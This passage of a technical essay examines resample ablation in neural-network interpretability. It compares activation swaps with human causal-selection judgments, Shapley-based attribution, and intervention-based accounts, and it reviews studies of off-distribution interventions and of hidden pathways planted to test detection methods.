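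Published work already links swapping activations to these indices. *Beyond Importance* (2026) calls a measure of this kind on transformer components "Interchange-Sobol Sensitivity" (Ilya Sobol introduced the indices). Li and Janson cite the early papers on the indices as related work, but point out that activations inside a network often depend on each other in ways that ordinary inputs don't.

The formulas assume independent factors, which matters when components depend on each other. Suppose two components always agree, and the network outputs 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The output is 1 on every ordinary input, so its variance is 0. Resampling one component can change the output. The total-order index is then undefined because it divides a positive number by zero, but the average change is still meaningful.

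### Frequencies without rules

None of these scores depends on what ought to happen. In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, participants tended to name the professor, who broke the rule, as the cause, even though professors always took pens and assistants never did.

Suppose a researcher built a dataset from the department's past and applied resample ablation to the one day when both took a pen. Replacing the professor's action with his action on another day would change nothing, because professors always take pens. Replacing the assistant's action would leave a pen. So the professor would score 0 and the assistant 1, the opposite of what people said. The necessity-sufficiency model can avoid this because the rule lowers the professor's sampling propensity.

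Changing the formula for the score wouldn't help, since the rule doesn't affect the draws. The researcher would have to change the draws, for example by giving more weight to days when people behaved as they should. Asiaee uses a standard technique, importance weighting, to draw interventions from one distribution and estimate an average over another, but it works only if the first distribution includes every case that matters in the second. In this department there is no day on which a professor left the pens alone, so the researcher would have to invent such days and decide how many to include. The calculation would then include prescriptive norms, but only because the researcher had supplied them.

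The dataset also determines what counts as statistically normal. If a researcher used only winning rounds from the game where the player needs both colours, the first ball would always be green, and so would its replacement. Resampling would never change either ball, so both would score 0. In the ball game the contents of the boxes determine the probabilities, but for a network the researcher must choose the inputs in the dataset.

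### Usual values in unusual combinations

Every combination of balls in the game can occur, and the rules determine who wins with each one. In a network, some combinations of activations never occur. Suppose two components both register which language a text is in. If the text is French and the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on an English text, the later parts of the network receive one signal for French and one for English. Each signal is common, but the unaltered network never produces them together.

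Li and Janson distinguish two ways such a replacement can distort a network's processing. The network may process the input as if it were a different input, or in a way that it never processed any input in training. The first resembles what people do when they imagine an alternative that could have happened. The second has no obvious counterpart in the ball game. If a player somehow drew an impossible combination, the rules would still determine whether he won. A network also gives some output for every combination, but it was never trained to respond sensibly to those that don't occur.

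Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that replacing single coordinates of an activation eventually combines normal values into an abnormal activation in almost every case. In their simplest example, an activation has two coordinates and its normal values fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the normal activation (r, 0) and the second from the normal activation (0, r) gives (r, r). Both coordinates are normal, but the point is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The only shape that avoids the problem is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because then every combination of normal values is normal.

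The proof shows that swaps will leave the normal region if a researcher makes enough of them, but not how often. If activations were spread evenly over the disc, a random swap would land outside it about 9% of the time (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²). Networks have thousands of coordinates with much more complicated relationships, so that figure is only an illustration.

Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in language models, though not resample ablation. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution. They don't conclude that the results are wrong, because a shift is harmless if it lies in a direction the rest of the network ignores. It is "pernicious" if it activates a pathway the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, because the intervention can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

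These cases are hard to tell apart because nobody knows in advance which pathways a real network uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts but switch on when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. In the most difficult version, a pathway works through 128 existing neurons and keeps each of them within its normal range, so that only their combination is abnormal.

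The researchers then tried to detect which successful interventions had relied on a hidden pathway. One test forces every later neuron back into its normal range and measures how much of the answer disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for pathways that push individual neurons out of range. For pathways that don't, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A test that compares whole patterns of activity did better, scoring at least 0.73 in six of the eight combinations of model and task, but was close to chance in the other two.

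Simpler checks did worse. One measured the distance between the altered activation and the nearest normal one, and on a task that involves choosing "he" or "she", it performed below chance for every model. Interventions that worked through hidden pathways tended to produce activations closer to normal ones than genuine interventions did.

Liu and Chen also looked for signs of the problem in models without added pathways. Their intervention closest to resample ablation replaced the whole activation at one word with its value on a matching prompt. None of the successful interventions of this kind relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring about one way that swaps can go wrong. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases that relied on the most difficult kind of added pathway, so it provides very little evidence about unusual combinations of normal values.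 It is still unknown how often ordinary resampling creates combinations that matter; the added pathways show only that researchers might not notice them.

### Components that back each other up

When either colour is enough and the player drew both, resampling either ball gives a score of 0. The same happens to components that do the same job. According to Chen and colleagues, OR gates in language models typically connect several backup paths for the same function. A researcher who resamples one path at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

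Low scores are therefore ambiguous. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), ablating the six attention heads that seemed most influential in a classification task lowered the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only about 0.01. The paper suggests that other parts of the network may have compensated, but doesn't test this. The heads might also have mattered less than their influence scores implied.

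Resampling both components at once distinguishes between these explanations. When either colour is enough to win, replacing both balls with a pair from another round turns the player's win into a loss with probability (1 − p)(1 − a) = 0.54, although each ball scores 0 alone. When he needs both colours, the joint score is 1 − pa = 0.96, which is less than 1.5, the sum of the separate scores of 0.9 and 0.6. A joint score above the sum suggests that the components can stand in for each other, and one below it suggests that they depend on each other.

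Averaging over a dataset is a simpler way to give the balls in the disjunctive game nonzero scores, but it works because the balls are independent, so in some rounds the player has only one colour. Now suppose that two components are always on or off together, that they are on with probability p, and that the outcome occurs if at least one is on. Resampling one of them changes nothing on inputs where both are on. On inputs where both are off, the replacement is sometimes on, and the outcome then occurs. The average change is p(1 − p), so each component gets a positive score, but that score doesn't reflect how the components work together. All of the change comes from runs where one is on and the other is off, which never happens in normal operation.

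Testing components in groups avoids this if the researcher resamples the whole group from the same input, but it quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs, and backups can involve more than two heads. Denoising finds OR gates without trying every combination, because restoring any one backup path brings back the outcome. Chen and colleagues warn that circuits found by denoising alone reproduce the network's behaviour less well, because they leave out parts of the AND gates.

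## Whether resample ablation models intuition or sets a standard

Resample ablation gives different scores from both models of human judgment, even in a game with two boxes of balls, so it isn't a literal model of how people choose causes. It could still be related to human judgment more loosely. Averaging over usual values might produce the kind of explanation people want, or the reasons it is sensible for people to favour abnormal causes might also apply to researchers. Resample ablation might also have a justification that has nothing to do with people.

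### Explaining against what is normal

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986 that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with similar events they remember and imagine, an account they called norm theory. Some features stay the same across these events while others vary. For example, someone judging a loan refusal might think of other applicants with the same income but different ages and addresses.

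Researchers have used norm theory to defend certain methods of feature attribution, which score each input of a model for its part in a prediction. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, cite it for the view that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with normal ones. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analyse 26 methods that work by removing features from a model, many of which average the model's output over other values of the removed features. They compare the features a method keeps to the fixed features in norm theory, and the ones it removes to those that vary. This suggests an argument:

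1. People explain an outcome by contrasting it with what normally happens.
2. Averaging a model's output over the usual values of a feature shows what would normally happen.
3. Methods for explaining models should give the kind of explanation people look for.
4. So these methods should average over usual values.

Resample ablation does something similar with activations, so the argument should support it too if it works.

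People seem to explain by contrast, often with something narrower than "what normally happens". If a student asks why an essay got a B+, Merrick and Taly think the right comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. They therefore want the person asking to choose the reference inputs, which supply the alternative values. In one of their examples, a model that predicts whether borrowers will default gives a rejected applicant a score of 0.28. When the reference inputs are all applications, whose scores average 0.14, the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio both get an attribution of 0.00. When they are accepted applications, whose scores average 0.05, the attributions are 0.02 and 0.03. Resampling from a whole dataset gives only the broader comparison.

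Covert and colleagues acknowledge that norm theory doesn't settle which distribution to use. It describes how people think, and people with different experiences have different ideas of what is normal. For guidance, they turn to the downhill rule, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1982. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to remove something surprising from the story. Covert and colleagues take this to favour drawing alternatives in proportion to how plausible they are given the features that stay fixed. Their interpretation therefore supports a different method from resample ablation, which ignores those features and so can combine a signal for French with one for English.

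Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the averaging itself, because the average output may be one that nobody would expect. In the ball game where the player needs both colours, the average result is 4% of a win, but every round ends in a win or a loss. They also argue that people choose a few meaningful contrasts instead of averaging all of them. Merrick and Taly found a misleading average in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out in the average.

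### Does averaging give human answers?

Even if people did average over normal alternatives, a method that averages might not match their judgments. Merrick and Taly study methods based on the Shapley value, which divides a cooperative game's payoff among its players. These methods treat the model's features as the players. They reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and draw values for the unrevealed ones from the reference inputs. A feature's score is the average change in the model's expected output from revealing that feature.

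In their example, a moving company's model recommends only men who are good lifters. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. The method scores a male applicant who lifts well as follows:

- If it reveals his lifting ability first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it reveals it second, the output rises from 0.5 to 1. The average rise is 0.45.
- If it reveals his sex first, the expected output stays at 0.5. If it reveals it second, the output rises from 0.9 to 1. The average rise is 0.05.

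The rarer feature gets nine times the score of the common one, although the model needs both. The ratings in the earlier experiments suggest that people would also favour the rarer feature. But Merrick and Taly treat the difference as an artifact of the data, because both features affect the model in the same way. So they appeal to human psychology but count a human-like result as a fault. This makes sense if the aim is to describe the model, but then agreement with human judgment can't justify the method.

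The resemblance also fails when either factor is enough. The same method, applied to the ball game with each box as a feature, gives 0.63 for the green ball and 0.33 for the blue one when the player needs both colours. When either colour is enough, both balls get 0.27, whereas people favour the common blue ball. If p is the chance of drawing a ball and a is the chance of drawing the other, the ball's score is (1 − p)(1 + a)/2 when both are needed and (1 − p)(1 − a)/2 when either is enough. In both games, a ball's score therefore rises as the ball becomes rarer, so the method reproduces abnormal inflation and supersession but gets abnormal deflation backwards.

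### From describing judgments to justifying a method

The argument also assumes that a method should give the kind of explanation people look for. Icard and colleagues propose their measure of causal strength to explain people's judgments, and the evidence for it is that it matches them. That doesn't show that the judgments are right, or that a researcher with a different aim should make similar ones. In Güver and Kneer's experiment, people rated Mark as more of a cause of the fire because he had refused to wear a green cap, and a measure that matched their judgments exactly would rate him higher for the same reason.

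Matching human judgment matters more when the aim is communication. If an applicant reads that income "caused" the refusal, they will probably understand the word in the ordinary way, and a score that ignores normality could mislead them. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what Shapley-based scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. This is a reason to explain the scores clearly, and perhaps to choose ones that readers will interpret correctly, but not to think that resampling describes a network more accurately.

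If its premises hold, this argument shows that explanations for people should contrast what happened with some relevant normal case, but not that the normal case is a random draw from a dataset.

### What choosing a cause is for

Hitchcock and Knobe ask what purpose the concept of an actual cause serves, since people could make predictions and rational decisions without it. They look for a clue in the influence of norms. Their answer, as *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* describes it, is that the concept picks out factors that are especially good targets for intervention. If so, favouring abnormal factors isn't a quirk, and researchers who study networks may have the same reason to do it:

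1. Choosing one cause among many is useful because it points to a good target for intervention.
2. The factors people choose usually are good targets.
3. Researchers also want to find good targets in a network.
4. So their measures should favour the factors that people would.

The ball game shows why the factors people choose might be good targets for intervention. Suppose someone can either make sure the next player draws a certain colour from a box or make sure he draws black from it. The table shows how much each intervention changes his chance of winning.

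| Ball and rule | Ensure the colour | Ensure black instead |
|---|---|---|
| Green, both colours needed | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| Blue, both colours needed | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Green, either colour enough | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Blue, either colour enough | +0.54 | −0.36 |

When the player needs both colours, green is the better target for someone who wants him to win, and the two are equally good for someone who wants him to lose. When either colour is enough, blue is the better target for someone who wants him to lose, and the two are equally good for someone who wants him to win. So whatever the goal, the ball that people favour is at least as good a target as the other. Woodward makes this argument using examples of matches and diseases, and credits it to Lara Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg.

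The match is closer for the goals that separate the two balls. Ensuring green raises the chance of winning by a(1 − p) when the player needs both colours, and ensuring black lowers it by p(1 − a) when either is enough. Both formulas change with p and a in the same directions as people's ratings, including the small reverse supersession effect. They are also the numerators of the squared version of Quillien's formula.

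For the other two goals, though, the argument makes the wrong prediction when we compare versions of a game. If the player needs both colours and someone wants him to lose, keeping green from him lowers his chance of winning by pa. This makes green a better target when it is more common, the opposite of abnormal inflation. The "at least as good" argument therefore explains why people choose one factor over another in the same game, but not why a factor's rating rises when it becomes rarer.

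### Where judgment and purpose diverge

Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) tested a case where this account makes a clear prediction. Two balls roll towards a third, which goes through a gate only if both of them hit it. Blockers stop both. Blocking either ball would have been enough to keep the third from going through the gate, so someone who wanted to change the outcome in future should pay more attention to the ball that the blockers usually stop. Participants had no preference between the two.

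Woodward points out that this fits if participants were thinking about how to reproduce the outcome, since blocking either ball would do that. But when either ball is enough and both get through, people favour the one that usually gets through, which makes sense only if they want to prevent the outcome. The intervention account therefore works only if people switch goals between cases, and it doesn't explain why they would.

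He also thinks that this account, like others, explains why people in the urn game rated the 50% urn above the 5% and 95% urns. The most likely way to draw two coloured balls is from the 50% and 95% urns, and the 50% urn is the less certain of the two. Directly calculating the effects of intervening gives a less clear-cut result. Ensuring a coloured ball raises the chance of winning by 0.475 for the 5% urn, 0.453 for the 50% urn and 0.025 for the 95% urn. Ensuring a black ball lowers it by 0.025, 0.453 and 0.475 respectively. The 50% urn is not the best target for either goal, but it is the only one that is close to the best for both.

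People also changed their ratings when the 95% urn gave a black ball, even though the urns were the same for the next player. Woodward explains this by saying that they first set aside the black ball because it didn't contribute to the win. This seems reasonable, but then advice about future interventions doesn't explain the ratings without an account of what happened this time. *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* makes a similar objection with Suzy and Billy. Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but stopping Suzy would protect the bottle no better than stopping Billy. Woodward can reply that this case involves no causal selection.

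Sometimes people would probably choose a worse target for intervention. In Woodward's example, a malnourished patient dies of an infection, and many other infections could have killed them. Since each infection is rarer than malnutrition, the necessity-sufficiency model favours the infection, and doctors would very likely put it on the death certificate. But treating malnutrition would probably save more people. Suppose 40% of a population is malnourished and there are ten possible infections, each with a 10% chance of striking and each fatal only to the malnourished. The death rate would be 26%. Eliminating the infection that killed this patient would lower it to 24.5%, while eliminating malnutrition would lower it to zero. Woodward knows of no experiment on such cases, but he thinks the intervention account could be a reason to criticise people's choices in them.

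If a judgment can be mistaken in light of its purpose, then the purpose is the standard and the judgment is only a rough guide to it. People may need a rough guide because they can't replay a fire a thousand times with and without the match, but researchers can rerun a network as often as their resources allow, so they can measure the effect of an intervention directly.

### What the purpose requires of an ablation

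Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour needs to know what would happen on its future inputs. So the dataset should resemble those inputs, and the other parts of the network should vary as they will on them. Resampling one component on a single input keeps the rest of the network as it was, so it can't show that preventing blue is six times as effective as preventing green when either colour is enough.

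The measure must also include sufficiency, which resampling on a single input leaves out. When the player needs both colours, green's entire advantage as a target comes from its sufficiency.

Random replacement is also an odd stand-in for intervention, because someone who intervenes sets the component to a chosen value. A single importance score may not even show which way to change the component. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x usually falls near 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2, and x gets an attribution of +2 because the average output is 0. The best value of x is 1, but someone who saw the +2 could naturally conclude that a higher x would be even better.

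A related idea is that people favour causes whose effects carry over to other situations. Woodward calls a cause robustly sufficient to the extent that it produces its effect under many different conditions. He cites experiments by Nadya Vasilyeva, Thomas Blanchard and Tania Lombrozo, among others, as evidence that people regard such relationships as especially good examples of causation. However, wanting causes that carry over isn't a reason to favour abnormal factors. Whether a poison kills those who take it doesn't depend on how many people do, and Woodward argues that causal claims are most useful in other situations when they don't depend on such frequencies. A researcher who wants findings that hold for new inputs should therefore check whether a component has the same effect across several datasets, instead of giving extra weight to whatever is rare in one of them.

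### Moral norms in a scientific measure

One objection to copying human judgment is that moral rules have no place in a measurement of a network. Woodward discusses a similar worry about causation in general, using an example from Jonathan Bebb and Helen Beebee. Jack, a gardener, fails to water some plants, and they die. They would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered them, but people say that only Jack caused their death. If they are right, what caused the death seems to depend partly on whose job it was to water the plants.

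He replies that causal selection is only one kind of causal judgment, and that different kinds answer different questions. Whether the plants would have lived if the Queen had watered them doesn't depend on anyone's duties. The question of whose behaviour it would be best to change does involve norms, but it can still have an objectively correct answer once the goal is clear. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, also resists the step from judgments to causation itself. She examines two main reasons for thinking that the influence of norms on causal judgments supports a normative theory of causation, and argues that each better supports a theory without norms.

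This reply answers the worry about objectivity, but it doesn't mean that every ablation should take rules into account. A rule matters when it is part of the researcher's question. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, and the researcher wants to know which components distinguish it from acceptable ones. It makes sense to take the replacement activations from runs where the model answered acceptably, just as Merrick and Taly compare a rejected applicant with accepted ones. The rule determines which runs to compare, but the effect of each replacement is a fact about the network.

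It's harder to see how a rule could apply to a component directly. In Gill and colleagues' experiments, a wire was or wasn't supposed to touch the battery. Training doesn't usually specify what a particular attention head is supposed to do, so the head often has no norm to violate.

If its premises hold, the argument from purpose supports measuring the effects of interventions on the inputs where someone might intervene, including the effect of adding what is missing. It doesn't support deliberately imitating human judgment or using ordinary resample ablation, which measures something else.

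### Whether an activation tells the network anything

The strongest case for resample ablation makes no claim about human judgment:

1. A researcher wants to know whether a network uses the information that a component's activation carries about the input.
2. Replacing the activation with one from an unrelated input removes that information.
3. So if the output doesn't change, the network wasn't using the information.

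This inference is sound for the inputs tested, as long as the researcher compares each new output with the original so that changes can't cancel out. An average change of zero then means that practically every replacement left the output unchanged. The converse is weaker, because a change could come from a combination of activations that never normally occurs.

But the argument isn't specific to resampling. Li and Janson's total ablations all remove the information, whatever value they insert. Merrick and Taly also prove that their method gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, whatever the reference distribution, as long as the draws don't depend on the features that stay fixed. Resampling's advantage over inserting zero or the mean is that it keeps activations in their usual range.

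The case for resampling is weaker when researchers want to measure how much information an activation carries. Suppose a question has two equally common answers, one component always indicates the right one, and the network gives that answer a probability of 99%. The component carries one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. Researchers can also measure the damage from ablation in bits, as the increase in the network's loss (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer). Half of the random replacements make the network give the wrong answer a probability of 99%, so resampling does about 3.3 bits of damage on average. If the network gave its answers a probability of 99.9% instead, the damage would be about 5 bits, although the component would still carry only one bit.

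The extra damage comes from feeding the network misleading values. Averaging its predictions over the replacements before measuring the damage removes the extra damage. The average prediction gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the damage is 0.99 bits, almost exactly the information the component carries.

Covert and colleagues show that methods that remove features and average predictions in this way measure information if two conditions hold. The replacement values must follow their distribution given the features that stay fixed, and the model must make the best possible predictions. They say the second condition rarely holds in practice, although training pushes models towards it. Resample ablation usually fails the first condition too, because it draws replacement values without regard to the rest of the network's activations.

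Meeting the first condition has a drawback too, because it can make a feature seem important even though the model never uses it. Merrick and Taly give the example of a hiring model that recommends every man and ignores lifting ability. Every good lifter in the data is male, so if an applicant lifts well, the model will recommend him. A method that uses this link gives his sex and lifting ability the same score of 0.05. Covert and colleagues conclude that such methods are useful for finding hidden relationships in data, but that other methods may be better for learning how a model works.

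### Stating the question first

When two components are always on or off together and either is enough for the outcome, resampling one of them sometimes changes the outcome, but keeping it permanently off changes nothing because the other component supplies the same signal. Resampling shows that the output can respond to the component, and keeping it off shows that the network doesn't need it, so the two results don't conflict.

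Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. They distinguish evidence about associations, evidence about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study of 50 papers, they found that readers could take roughly half of 186 claims to mean more than the evidence supported. In a common example, researchers show that changing some components changes the output and then call those components "the" mechanism, which suggests that they are necessary and that no others could do the same job.

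Causal selection usually concerns a particular case, such as why this player won. Ablation results averaged over a dataset concern the effects of interventions in general, so they don't answer such questions by themselves. Joshi and colleagues think that a claim about a particular case also requires a model of what to hold fixed, and they leave open when swapping activations gives the right answer. Researchers can at least run a network again on the same input, whereas they can't rerun a forest fire.

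Once the question is precise, it often determines the replacement:

| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Does the output respond to this component when the rest stays as it was? | Activations from random inputs |
| What does this component add to what the rest of the network already carries? | Activations that fit the rest, with the predictions averaged |
| How well could the network do with no information from this component? | The constant that does the least damage |
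| Could the behaviour arise in a system built without this component? | Zero |
| Why did the network give this output and not another? | Activations from inputs chosen for the contrast |

The choice of how to remove a feature should depend on the question being asked, and an evaluation can't settle it because the result can depend on how the evaluation itself removes features. Covert and colleagues compared two ways of explaining how a network recognised a handwritten digit. They scored each by removing the pixels it ranked as important and measuring how much worse the network did. When they removed pixels by setting them to zero, the explanation that had also used zeros scored better. When they used a second network trained to cope with missing pixels, the explanation based on that network scored better.

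A researcher who asks whether a network uses a component also has to specify the inputs, because the component may affect the output on sentences with two names but not on recipes.
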